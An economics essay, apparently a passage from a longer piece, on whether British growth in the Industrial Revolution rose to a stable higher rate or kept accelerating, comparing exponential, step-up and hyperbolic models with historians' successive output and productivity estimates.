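# The Industrial Revolution as an episode of accelerating growth, and whether growth settled at a higher rate

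## What happened to growth, and what it means to settle or to diverge

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand work on farms and in small workshops to machine production in factories, with coal supplying heat and power. It began in Britain and is usually dated from about 1760 to the middle of the nineteenth century. Cotton spinning mechanised early and fast. Ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, steam engines, first used to drain mines, began to power mills, and from the 1830s railways connected the new industrial towns. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States followed during the nineteenth century, and other countries later. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, a survey of British national income since the Domesday Book, Broadberry (2022) estimates that farming's share of the labour force fell from 37 percent in 1759 to 24 percent in 1841, while industry's share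 rose from 34 to 46 percent.

The economy also began to grow faster. By Broadberry's estimates, Britain's total output rose by about 0.5 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 1.2 percent in the second half, and 2.1 percent in the first half of the nineteenth. Growth of two percent, unremarkable today, was new then mainly because the population was growing fast at the same time. When incomes in England rose after the Black Death and after the Civil War, the population was falling. That left more land and tools for each survivor, but a country cannot keep growing that way for long.

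It is less clear what happened to the growth rate afterwards. It may have risen once and then settled at a higher value, or it may still have been rising over the period the British figures cover. Forecasters care which is true because they use the episode as a precedent for what artificial intelligence could do to growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of that literature by Trammell and Korinek, takes the first view. It uses the Industrial Revolution as its example of a permanent increase in the growth rate, from near zero to something over two percent a year worldwide, and lists separately the cases in which growth accelerates without bound. Choosing between these readings requires specifying which quantity grew and what "settling" would look like in the data.

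### Measures of growth

Total output, which economists call real gross domestic product (real GDP), is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. Output per person is total output divided by the population. The growth rate of either is the percentage by which it rises in a year. When these percentages are small, growth of total output equals population growth plus growth of output per person. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Broadberry's 2.1 percent consists of 1.3 percent from population and 0.7 percent from output per person (the parts don't sum to 2.1 because of rounding). Population growth therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the famous acceleration to two percent.

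Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined. Economists use it as a rough measure of technology and efficiency. They calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by its importance in production, from the growth of output. Because TFP growth is a residual, it includes any errors in the output and input series. In Broadberry's accounts, output grew by 1.1 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, and TFP growth accounted for 0.3 percentage points of that. Between the 1830s and the 1860s, output grew twice as fast, but TFP growth was still under 0.4 percent a year.

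Whether growth accelerated much can therefore depend on how it is measured. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity grew by 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860, or about 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year. They attribute much of the faster output growth to land becoming less important in production, and less of it to faster productivity growth.

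Doubling time is the number of years a quantity would take to double if it kept its current growth rate. It is about 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. (The 70 is rounded from 69.3, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2.) Output doubles in about 140 years at 0.5 percent annual growth and in about 35 years at 2 percent.

Charts of long-run growth can mislead when they use a linear scale, because anything that grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough looks flat for centuries and then seems to explode. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100, and the slope of the line shows the growth rate. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. If growth moves from one constant rate to a higher one, the line bends and then runs straight again, more steeply. If the growth rate is still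 rising, the line keeps bending upwards, which is the pattern to look for in the record after 1870.

### What can level off

Write Y for output and dY/dt for the amount by which it is rising per year at a given moment. Exponential growth, the reference case, is growth at a constant percentage rate g:

dY/dt = gY, which gives Y(t) = Y₀e^(gt)

Here Y₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. Output grows by a constant g percent a year, so the amount added each year rises as output rises.

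The most familiar kind of levelling off concerns the level of output. A population of yeast in a jar multiplies until it runs short of sugar, and its numbers trace an S-curve. The usual formula for that is

dY/dt = gY(1 − Y/K)

with K as the ceiling. While Y is small the bracket is close to one and growth is nearly exponential; when Y reaches half of K the growth rate has fallen to half of g; near K it has fallen almost to zero. British output did nothing of the kind after 1870. It went on rising.

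The growth rate can level off while output does not. In a step up in the growth rate, g itself moves along an S-curve, from an old value g₁ to a new value g₂:

dY/dt = g(t)Y, with g(t) = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/s))

The year m is the midpoint of the change, and s sets how many years the change takes. The economy grows exponentially at g₁ long before m and at g₂ long after it. The formula puts no ceiling on output. An economy that has "settled" in this sense at 2 percent a year still multiplies its output about sevenfold every century.

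People easily confuse the growth rate with the rate at which it rises. Suppose growth is 1 percent in one generation, 2 percent in the next and 3 percent in the one after. The acceleration is steady at one percentage point per generation, so in a sense it has levelled off, but the growth rate keeps rising for as long as the pattern lasts, and the line on a logarithmic chart keeps getting steeper. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that help to build their successors, gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The quantity then follows e^(0.05t²), which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date.

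A historian who reports that growth "stopped accelerating" implies that the growth rate rose and then settled at a higher level, whereas if only "the acceleration stopped increasing," the growth rate could still be rising.

### Growth that diverges

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising without limit. The best-known form of it is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level:

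dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b above 0

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is 1, an economy that has doubled in size grows twice as fast as before. A feedback loop of this sort is easy to imagine, since a larger economy can support more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas make the economy larger. When b is exactly 0 the formula collapses to exponential growth. When b is the least bit above it, output does not merely grow faster and faster. It reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If t* is that date, the growth rate at any earlier time is

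growth rate = 1/(b(t* − t))

so that it depends only on b and on how many years are left.

It is not obvious why a curve should get to infinity in a finite time, and Ord's paper has a tidy way of seeing it. Let output follow any rule of the form dY/dt = f(Y), where f stays positive. If output is rising by f(Y) a year, then a small gain dY takes dY/f(Y) years. Adding up these times for all the gains from the starting level to infinity gives the total length of the climb:

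t* = ∫ dY/f(Y), taken from Y₀ to infinity

The curve reaches infinity in a finite number of years, and so has a singularity, if and only if the integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

For exponential growth, f(Y) is gY and the integral is a logarithm, which grows without bound, so there is no singularity. For hyperbolic growth, the integral equals 1/(bg₀), where g₀ is the starting growth rate. An economy with b = 1 that starts at 0.5 percent a year would therefore reach the singularity in 1/0.005, or 200, years. The condition also rules out a singularity after a step up in growth, whatever its cause, if the growth rate can never exceed some g₂. Output then cannot grow faster than an exponential at rate g₂, which never reaches infinity in finite time.

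Between exponential and hyperbolic growth there is a gap, though a narrow one. Ord's example is

dY/dt = Y log Y

in which the growth rate equals the logarithm of output. Since the logarithm has no upper limit, the growth rate has none either, and growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(Y log Y) is log(log Y), which creeps up with extreme slowness and still passes every bound in the end. Hence no singularity. The solution is Y₀ raised to the power e^t (for Y₀ above 1), and output squares itself at regular intervals: from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Under hyperbolic growth with b = 1 it takes a doubling of output to double the growth rate. Here it takes a squaring.

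The gap is narrow. Replacing log Y with its square makes the integral finite and brings back the singularity. Economists who write growth as a power of Y don't encounter the intermediate case, because every super-exponential curve of that form has a singularity. Ord thinks Y log Y could arise quite naturally, for instance if each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, but he concedes that small frictions would push a real process out of the gap. The example is less useful as a forecast than as a reminder that evidence of a rising growth rate is not enough to show that the curve has a singularity.

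### Two curves through 1720 and 1870

A worked example shows how little we can infer from the early data. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to look roughly like Britain's total output. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output (b = 1) and is 0.5 percent a year in 1720. By the formula above, the singularity lies 200 years ahead, in 1920. The growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the years remaining, so it reaches 1 percent in 1820, 2 percent in 1870 and 4 percent in 1895. Output doubles over the first 100 years, then again over the next 50 and the next 25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

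The second path is a step up that passes through the same two rates, with g₁ at 0.5 percent, g₂ at 2.2 percent, the midpoint of the change in 1835, and s equal to 17.5 years. The table compares the two paths, with output set to 100 in 1720.

| Year | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Growth rate, step up | Output, hyperbolic | Output, step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1720 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1770 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 133 | 129 |
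| 1820 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 200 | 183 |
| 1850 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 286 | 275 |
| 1870 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 400 | 398 |
| 1895 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 800 | 671 |
| 1910 | 10% | 2.2% | 2,000 | 929 |
| 1919 | 100% | 2.2% | 20,000 | 1,130 |

Up to 1870 the two paths never differ by more than 9 percent in level or 0.3 of a percentage point in growth rate. Perfect annual figures would have shown the growth rate on the second path climbing less steeply after 1850 than before, but nobody had such figures then or has them now. Broadberry's tables give British output growth of 0.49 percent a year from 1700 to the 1750s and 0.69 percent from 1700 to 1759. That difference of 0.2 of a point, over nearly the same years, is most of the gap in growth rates needed to tell the paths apart. Bad harvests, wars and trade cycles cause far larger swings in individual years.

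The date of the singularity is fragile in the same way. Two growth rates at two dates are enough to fix both b and t*, which is why the example gives a precise date of 1920. If the rate in 1870 were 1.5 percent instead of 2, the date would move to 1945, and if it were 2.5 percent, the date would move to about 1908. For the step up, many values of g₂ are compatible with the record to 1870, because it is hard to infer the top of an S-curve from its lower part. Even an observer who was sure that growth would settle could not have said at what rate.

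More data of the same kind would help less than one might hope. The blow-up condition concerns f(Y) at every level of output up to infinity, but historical data cover only a finite range. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation. They are still evidence, but weaker evidence than a good fit suggests.

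These two curves separate quickly in later years, however. By 1890 the hyperbolic path grows at 3.3 percent a year and the step up at 2.1 percent. Over 1870–1913, growth averages 4.6 percent a year on the hyperbolic path and 2.1 percent on the step up. Broadberry's figure for the United Kingdom in those years is 1.9 percent. Moving the hyperbola's singularity to a later date would only delay the mismatch, because the growth rate on any hyperbola keeps rising, and a flat rate over four decades fits none of them well.

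A milder super-exponential is harder to rule out, because the slower the acceleration, the longer the record needed to show that it didn't happen. If the growth rate follows a rule of the Y log Y type through the same two points, it doubles every 75 years, from 0.5 percent in 1720 to 1 percent in 1795, 2 percent in 1870, 4 percent in 1945 and 8 percent in 2020. This path implies growth of 2.5 percent a year for 1870–1913, which is above the British record, but not wildly. For 1950–1973 it implies 4.7 percent, while Britain grew at 2.9 percent in its best decades of the century.

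All of this tests only Britain, which is arguably the wrong country to test after 1870. The United States was overtaking it as the country with the highest output per person, so growth could have slowed in Britain while still accelerating at the frontier. The test needs data for the frontier economy, meaning the country or group of countries with the highest productivity at the time, and for the world as a whole. The data should also cover output per person and TFP, since total output can keep growing at a steady rate if faster population growth offsets slower growth in output per person.

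### Where the equation must fail

Nobody who fits a hyperbola to economic data expects infinite output, because land, energy and working hours are finite. The singularity is a property of the equation, and it implies that some influence the equation leaves out must become important before the date t*. Ord points out that physicists treat the singularities in their models the same way. Until that influence becomes important, the model may still be a good one, and may describe a long acceleration better than an exponential would.

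The equation dY/dt = f(Y) lets today's output speed up today's growth with no delay. In the 1720–1920 example, this becomes a problem around 1895, after which output has to double in twelve and a half years, then in a little over six, then in about three. If the feedback runs through people, with higher output supporting more children who grow up to have more ideas, each cycle takes about twenty years, however prosperous the society is. Machines, mines and railways also take time to build.

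Ord adds the delay back into the model. If each trip around the loop takes some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible no matter how steeply f rises. Growth can still be super-exponential. If each trip adds a fixed proportion to the total, and the trips become shorter until they reach their minimum length, the growth rate climbs for a while and then holds steady at a higher value. During the climb, growth would have looked hyperbolic to anyone living through it. Ord's subject is AI research, but the algebra applies to any such loop. A hyperbola that fits the years to 1870 and a step up in the growth rate that fits the whole period could therefore both describe the same mechanism.

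The most famous hyperbola of this kind describes world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), fitted 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a curve whose exponent b was almost exactly 1. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent. The fit put the singularity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title named Friday 13 November. *Time* reported when the paper appeared that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The curve still did remarkably well for a while. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the actual population was slightly ahead of it. For the start of 2020, however, the formula gives about 27 billion people, while the actual population was less than 8 billion.

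The growth rate departed from von Foerster's curve decades before the population level did. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who places the peak in the growth rate of world population in the early 1960s, only a few years after von Foerster's paper came out. Population stayed close to the curve for some thirty years after that peak, even though the growth rate was no longer rising with population, as the curve assumes. It then diverged from the curve permanently. Falling birth rates, which the equation does not include, slowed growth long before crowding could.

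## How fast British growth rose between 1700 and 1870

Britain had no national accounts during the Industrial Revolution, so historians later estimated every growth rate for the period from records kept for other purposes. Their estimates have changed a good deal. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Nick Crafts and Knick Harley revised the previous generation's estimates, largely by recombining data already in use, and growth came to look more gradual. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, reckons that their revisions nearly halved the estimated growth of output per person.

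### Adding up an economy from partial records

In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) produced the first annual series of British GDP for those years, using the usual method of adding up output sector by sector. For grain, they multiply the acreage sown with each crop by its yield per acre, which they take from farm accounts and probate inventories (lists of a dead person's goods). They then subtract the grain that farmers kept for seed and the oats and pulses that working animals ate. For livestock, they multiply the number of animals by the proportion that gave milk, wool or meat and by the yield of each. Where nobody counted the animals, they estimate the number partly from sales at London's Smithfield market.

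Industry has better records, at least for goods that attracted attention at the time, such as iron and cotton. For printing, the number of new English book titles has to stand in for output. The evidence is weakest for services. Broadberry and van Leeuwen measure government by its spending, adjusted for price changes, and assume that domestic service grew in line with population. That assumption is reasonable, but it means that domestic service can't add to the growth of output per person.

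Tons of iron and gallons of milk can't be added directly, so historians weight each series by value added, which is the value of what an industry sells minus the value of the materials and services it buys from others. Total growth is then the average of the industries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of value added. The result depends heavily on the weights when one industry grows many times faster than the rest, as cotton did in eighteenth-century Britain.

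### Why the weight of cotton matters

The German economist Walther Hoffmann, whose index of British industry appeared in English in 1955, had series for only 56 percent of industrial output, including cotton and iron. He scaled up every weight in proportion to reach 100 percent, which in effect assumed that the unrecorded industries grew as fast as the average of the recorded ones. As a result, cotton and iron each counted for about 12 percent of the index, although each made up only about 6 percent of industry. Harley and Crafts independently noticed this and corrected it by keeping cotton and iron at their true shares and scaling up only the other industries.

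A simplified calculation shows how much the estimated growth of industry depends on the weight given to cotton. By Harley's figures, cotton output rose by 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815, while most industries grew by between 40 and 200 percent. If everything except cotton doubled, total industrial output grew by 2.0 percent a year if cotton's share of it in 1770 was 2 percent, by 2.7 percent if the share was 6 percent, and by 3.4 percent if it was 12 percent. The year in which the share is measured also matters. If cotton's share was 6 percent in 1815 rather than in 1770, the growth rate falls to 1.7 percent, because cotton's share must then have been tiny in 1770.

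Growth estimates also depend on prices, because historians often know what an industry earned and have to divide by a price to get the quantity it made. Mokyr describes a dispute over this in *Editor's Introduction*, which opens a collection on the economics of the Industrial Revolution. Javier Cuenca argued in 1994 that cotton prices fell faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley had allowed, so the same earnings meant more cloth. His correction raised the estimated growth of industrial output in the last decades of the eighteenth century from 1.27 to 2.61 percent a year. Crafts and Harley disputed his price series and pointed out that his figures made cotton a far larger part of industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed.

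Cuenca's correction is smaller for the whole economy. It raises the estimated growth of total output between 1760 and 1801 from about 1 percent a year to about 1.4 percent. Over four decades, total output then rises by 75 percent instead of 49 percent. Since the population grew by about 40 percent, output per person rises by about a quarter instead of about 6 percent.

### The successive estimates

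Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the older generation's standard figures in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). They relied heavily on overseas trade, and treated export booms caused by war and growing colonial populations as signs of technical progress at home. For farming, they assumed that each person ate a constant amount of corn, which Crafts thought indefensible when incomes and relative prices were changing. Charles Feinstein (1981) supplied growth accounts that split output growth into inputs and TFP. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) then lowered the estimate of industrial growth, Crafts extended the revision to the whole economy in his 1985 book, and the two restated their joint view in 1992. In 1995 Crafts added education to the inputs. Broadberry and co-authors rebuilt the series from 1270 to 1870 in a 2015 book.

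The table gives annual growth rates in percent. Mokyr compiled the figures for output per person under Deane and Cole and under Crafts. Start and end years differ slightly between sources.

| Estimate | Period | Total output | Output per person | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole, 1962 | 1700–1760 | – | 0.44 | – |
| | 1760–1800 | – | 0.52 | – |
| | 1800–1830 | – | 1.61 | – |
| | 1830–1870 | – | 1.98 | – |
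| Feinstein, 1981 | 1760–1800 | 1.1 | – | 0.2 |
| | 1801–1831 | 2.7 | – | 1.3 |
| | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | – | 0.8 |
| Harley, 1982 | 1770–1815 | 1.3 | 0.33 | – |
| | 1815–1841 | 2.2 | 0.86 | – |
| Crafts, 1985 | 1700–1760 | – | 0.3 | – |
| | 1760–1800 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| | 1801–1831 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1760–1801 | 1.0 | – | 0.1 |
| Crafts, 1995 | 1760–1780 | 0.6 | – | 0.05 |
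| | 1831–1873 | 2.4 | – | 0.35 |
| Broadberry and co-authors, 2015 and later | 1700–1750 | 0.5 | 0.15 | – |
| | 1750–1800 | 1.2 | 0.43 | – |
| | 1800–1850 | 2.1 | 0.7 | – |
| | 1690s–1830s | 1.1 | – | 0.3 |
| | 1830s–1860s | about 2.2 | – | under 0.4 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | 1600–1800 | – | – | 0.2 |
| | 1810–1860 | – | – | 0.5 |

Estimates of total output growth are similar for the late eighteenth century but differ for 1800–1830, when Feinstein puts growth at 2.7 percent a year and Crafts at 2.0. The gap is proportionally larger for output per person, because subtracting similar population growth from each estimate leaves a small remainder. Deane and Cole's figure for 1800–1830 is 1.61 percent a year, about three times Crafts's 0.52.

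The estimates differ in the pattern of TFP growth as well as its size. In Feinstein's accounts, TFP growth jumps to 1.3 percent a year after 1800 and then drops back, as one would expect of a spurt, whereas in Crafts's it rises in each period. His later figures are lower mainly because they count a better-educated workforce as an input instead of as productivity. On those figures, total output growth rose by 1.8 percentage points between 1760–1780 and 1831–1873, and faster TFP growth accounts for one-sixth of that rise.

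Mokyr lists growth of output per person in 1830–1870 as 1.98 percent a year for both Crafts and Deane and Cole, but the figure for Crafts looks wrong. Crafts's own accounts for 1831–1860 have total output growing by 2.5 percent a year and the labour force by 1.4 percent, which leaves about 1.1 percent per worker. Later work also points to something near 1 percent.

### Productivity from wages and population

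A second way to estimate growth is to add up incomes instead of output, since everything an economy produces becomes somebody's wages, rent or profit. Productivity can be measured similarly, using what is known as the dual approach. If wages, rents and returns to capital all rise relative to prices, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs. Gregory Clark applied this approach to England from 1209 onwards. On his figures, English productivity was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. This is hard to believe, since Robert Allen estimates that total factor productivity in farming alone was 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark's result was partly due to an error in his 2010 series that created a spurious fall in the 1540s.

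Bouscasse and colleagues use wages differently. They start from the observation that in an economy with a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages, since each has less land to work with. In logarithms their simplest version is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l the number of workers, a productivity and φ a constant. The number α gives the strength of the crowding effect. Once it is known, wages and population are enough to work out productivity. To find it they use the Black Death, which killed so many people between the 1340s and the 1360s that changes in productivity hardly mattered by comparison. The rise in wages over those years, set against the fall in population, gives an α of 0.70. With that value, an England whose population doubled while wages stayed level must have become about 60 percent more productive, because wages would otherwise have fallen by nearly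 40 percent.

Between 1300 and 1630, England's population fell and wages rose, then population recovered and wages fell back to where they had started. Wages in 1630 were no higher than in 1300, when the population was the same size, which implies that productivity had not grown. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. When the model allows this first change to fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800, the most likely date is 1600, though not overwhelmingly so. In the simple version of the model, the probability that the change came before 1640 is 60 percent.

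The evidence for the second change, around 1810, is weaker. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that the Industrial Revolution brought a break then, and estimate only how much growth changed. Their estimate depends on what the model includes. With land and labour alone, productivity growth after 1810 is 19 percent per decade, or nearly 2 percent a year. Adding capital lowers it to 16 percent per decade. In the preferred version, land also becomes less important in production after 1760, as coal replaces the fields that fed horses and the forests that supplied firewood, and the estimate drops to 5 percent per decade, with a range of 3 to 8. In that version, the increase in output from 1 percent more land falls from 0.54 percent to 0.29 percent by 1860.

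The same dataset yields either an abrupt surge in productivity or a mild one, depending on whether escaping the shortage of land counts as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how detailed a model one wants. Either way, the escape counts as part of the acceleration in growth, but whether it counts as faster invention is ambiguous, since the steam engine was itself an invention. Small changes in method also matter. In a March 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that productivity grew by 3 percent per decade from 1600 to 1760 and by 6 percent per decade from 1770.

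### From take-off to gradual acceleration

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economist Walt Rostow called the sudden rise in growth a "take-off", a short spurt that lifts an economy into self-sustaining growth. Britain was his model case, and Deane and Cole's figures seemed to support his account.

Lower estimates of growth between 1760 and 1830 overturned this picture, both for those seventy years and for the centuries before. Historians know the British economy of the mid-nineteenth century fairly well and work backwards from it, so the slower the growth before then, the richer Britain must have been at the start. Output per person doubled between 1760 and 1830 on Deane and Cole's rates but rose by a quarter on Crafts's, which makes Britons in 1760 about 60 percent better off than Deane and Cole had thought. A country that rich had already been growing for some time, so the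 revision in effect moved growth from the Industrial Revolution to earlier centuries.

Komlos adds that the take-off looked steep partly because scholars compared it with the relatively stagnant decades just before 1760. He would compare the late eighteenth century with the late sixteenth, the last time European economies had expanded quickly. Mokyr objects to Rostow for a different reason, arguing that mechanised industry was at first too small for even very fast growth within it to make the whole economy jump. He considers it settled that long-run aggregate growth shows no sharp break, and thinks historians shouldn't expect one.

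Mokyr reports that David Landes disagrees in the same collection, still holding that growth of output per person accelerated enough to count as a turning point. Aggregate growth is also only one possible measure. Patents rose sharply from the late 1750s. Cotton output grew by 1.4 percent a year before 1760 and 7.6 percent a year over the next four decades, while growth in iron output rose from 0.6 to 4.1 percent a year. Mokyr doubts that any test could decide which of these series measures the Industrial Revolution.

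### Whether averages hide the revolution

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson rejected the gradualist account in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). One of their two objections was that its growth figures were too low. Crafts and Harley had no direct figures for much of the economy and filled the gaps with cautious guesses. They assumed, for instance, that services grew no faster than industry, although transport, finance and the law were visibly changing. They also left out glass, pottery, distilling and chemicals, all of which saw important inventions. Counts of pieces or tons seldom capture improvements in quality, and small firms, where much of the inventing may have happened, left few account books. Berg and Hudson argued that such errors do not cancel out, because nearly all of them hide growth.

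Berg and Hudson's other objection would hold even if the figures were perfect. A national average can change slowly while regions and trades change radically. Employers used the labour of women and children in new ways, and whole districts came to specialise in one product. Berg and Hudson also objected to dividing the economy into a modern and a traditional sector, since papermaking mechanised but grew slowly, while coal mining expanded fast using old methods. To warn against trusting aggregates, they cited Crafts's own comparison of industrial output in seven European countries, in which only Britain and Hungary showed a long rise in the trend growth rate. Germany and Russia did not, though nobody doubts that their industries were transformed.

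In 1997, Peter Temin used trade evidence to test whether progress had been confined to cotton, iron and a few other industries. If it had been, Britain should have exported those goods and imported the rest. But it also exported linen, glass, beer, buttons, soap and candles, which suggests those industries were improving too.

Crafts and Harley wrote in 1992 that they had never denied there was a revolution, and they agreed that new industrial techniques had changed Britain's economic and social structure. But they denied that those techniques had made national income leap within a generation. They estimated that productivity improvements added only about a third of a percentage point a year to national income growth before the second quarter of the nineteenth century, because a new technology takes decades to spread widely enough to affect the total. Their reply to Temin was a model of the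 British economy in which farming runs into diminishing returns while the population grows. Such a country has to pay for imported food with whatever it can sell, so it will export a wide range of manufactures even if few of them are improving quickly.

Little about the second point remains in dispute, because rapid change in Lancashire is compatible with slow growth in the national total. The first point matters more for the growth rate, because it gives a reason to think the revised figures are too low. It does not show by how much, and the only quantified correction, Cuenca's, raises the growth of total output by 0.4 percentage points.

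### Testing for breaks

David Greasley and Les Oxley (1994) tried to settle the matter by testing whether the effects of shocks to industrial output changed over time. Suppose a bad year cuts output by 5 percent. If output then returns to its old trend line, the shock was temporary, and economists call the series trend-stationary. If growth resumes but the loss remains, the shock was permanent, and the series has a unit root. Greasley and Oxley proposed that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct epoch if shocks were permanent during it and temporary before and after. They found this pattern in industrial output from 1700 to 1913, with the epoch running from 1780 to 1851.

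The usual test, named after David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, checks whether a series that has strayed from its trend tends to return to it. The result depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the true trend bends but the statistician assumes a straight line, temporary shocks to output will look permanent. Crafts and Terence Mills made this objection in 1994. They also argued that a revolution in growth should mean a large rise in the trend growth rate, whether or not shocks are permanent.

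They returned to the question when annual estimates for six centuries became available. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, took the figures of Broadberry and co-authors, extended them to 1913, and fitted straight trend lines that could change slope at a few dates. For output per person they found these trend growth rates, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

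| Period | Trend growth of output per person, percent a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| After 1822 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

The first row leaves out the Black Death, which caused a one-time rise of 36 percent in output per person but did not change its trend. Growth then accelerated twice, with a slowdown in between. In the decades after 1663 it came close to the nineteenth-century rate, and the intervals for the two rates overlap, but this lasted only 44 years. After 1822 Britain sustained growth of 1 percent a year for far longer, while its population was also growing fast.

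Trend growth in total output rose from 0.60 percent a year in 1477–1781 to 2.04 percent in 1782–1913. Trend growth in industrial output rose at the same date, from 0.67 to 2.66 percent. Total output sped up forty years before output per person did, and faster population growth accounts for most of the lag.

Crafts and Mills then fitted a cubic trend to the years after 1781, which matched total and industrial output better than a straight line but brought no improvement for output per person. On the cubic trend, growth of total output rises smoothly to a peak of 2.27 percent a year in 1857, and that of industrial output to 2.99 percent in 1842, before both slow. For industrial output from 1782 to 1913, the Dickey–Fuller test narrowly fails to rule out permanent shocks at the 5 percent level with a straight trend but clearly rules them out with the cubic, which removes most of the case for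 Greasley and Oxley's epoch.

The result therefore depends on the series. The tests find several breaks in output per person. For total output, they find either one break around 1781 or, with a slightly better fit, a smooth rise and fall in growth. The fall may come from the choice of curve. When the logarithm of output follows a cubic, its growth rate follows a parabola, which cannot rise and then stay level, so this curve could not show a lasting step up in growth. A more flexible smoothing method also shows growth in total output rising and then falling, with a peak of 2.41 percent in 1851, but the margin of error runs from 0.8 to 4.0 percent. By that method, no difference in trend growth between any two periods is statistically significant.

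The break dates are less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, guided by Broadberry and co-authors' account of the same data, and the intervals don't allow for the possibility that a date is wrong. Greasley and two co-authors (2013) allowed exactly two breaks in output per person between 1270 and 2011 and dated them to 1582 and 1853. Output per person clearly grew faster in the later nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, but the year in which its growth changed is uncertain.

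### Fewer and shallower contractions

Trend lines smooth away the bad years, and in the eighteenth century there were a great many of them. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, separate the years in which output per person rose from those in which it fell. Average growth over a long period is then

g = (share of growing years × average rise) + (share of shrinking years × average fall)

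with falls counted as negative numbers. For Britain across the start of the Industrial Revolution the parts are these:

| | 1700–1750 | 1750–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which output per person grew | 52% | 54% |
| Average change in growing years | +2.85% | +2.47% |
| Average change in shrinking years | −2.78% | −1.98% |
| Contribution of growing years | +1.48 | +1.34 |
| Contribution of shrinking years | −1.33 | −0.91 |
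| Average growth of output per person, a year | 0.15% | 0.43% |

Britain's average growth rose after 1750 because its bad years became much milder, even though its good years were, on average, slightly worse than before. In Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain, output per person fell in about half of all years before the nineteenth century and in about a third during it. Broadberry and Wallis conclude that historians have focused too much on why Britain invented things and too little on why its economy shrank less. They point out that coke smelting was widely used in China under the Northern Song, seven centuries before Abraham Darby. They look to political institutions for the ultimate cause, and rule out faster technical progress because it should have made the good years better as well as the bad years milder.

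That last step is open to question, because a modest rise in underlying growth in a steadier economy fits the evidence as well as a decline in shrinking does. If growth after 1750 had been higher by the same 0.28 of a percentage point every year, the contributions of growing and shrinking years would each have risen by about 0.14. If the swings around the average had also become smaller, that could have lowered the contribution of growing years by about 0.28 and raised that of shrinking years by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. Together, these changes would lower the contribution of growing years by 0.14 and raise that of shrinking years by 0.42, as in the table. Better records would also make the swings look smaller, because errors in annual estimates create both false rises and false falls.

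Growth became steadier only partly because farming, with its harvest failures, made up a smaller share of the economy. Broadberry and Wallis calculate that if agriculture had kept its 1381 share of over 45 percent, instead of falling to 22 percent, total output would still have grown by 1.74 percent a year in 1800–1870, compared with 2.07 percent with the smaller share. Industry was the only sector in which, between 1270–1348 and 1800–1870, years of expansion came to add more to growth and years of contraction came to subtract less.

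## How a few fast-growing industries raised the growth of the whole economy

In the late eighteenth century, British cotton output grew several times as fast as total British output, but cotton was still a small part of the economy. A fast-growing industry adds more to total growth as its share of the economy rises, so total growth can speed up for decades even if no industry grows faster than before.

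### Two sectors at constant rates

Suppose a modern sector makes 5 percent of all output and grows by 5 percent a year, while everything else grows by 0.5 percent. Growth of total output is the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

g = 5x + 0.5(1 − x)

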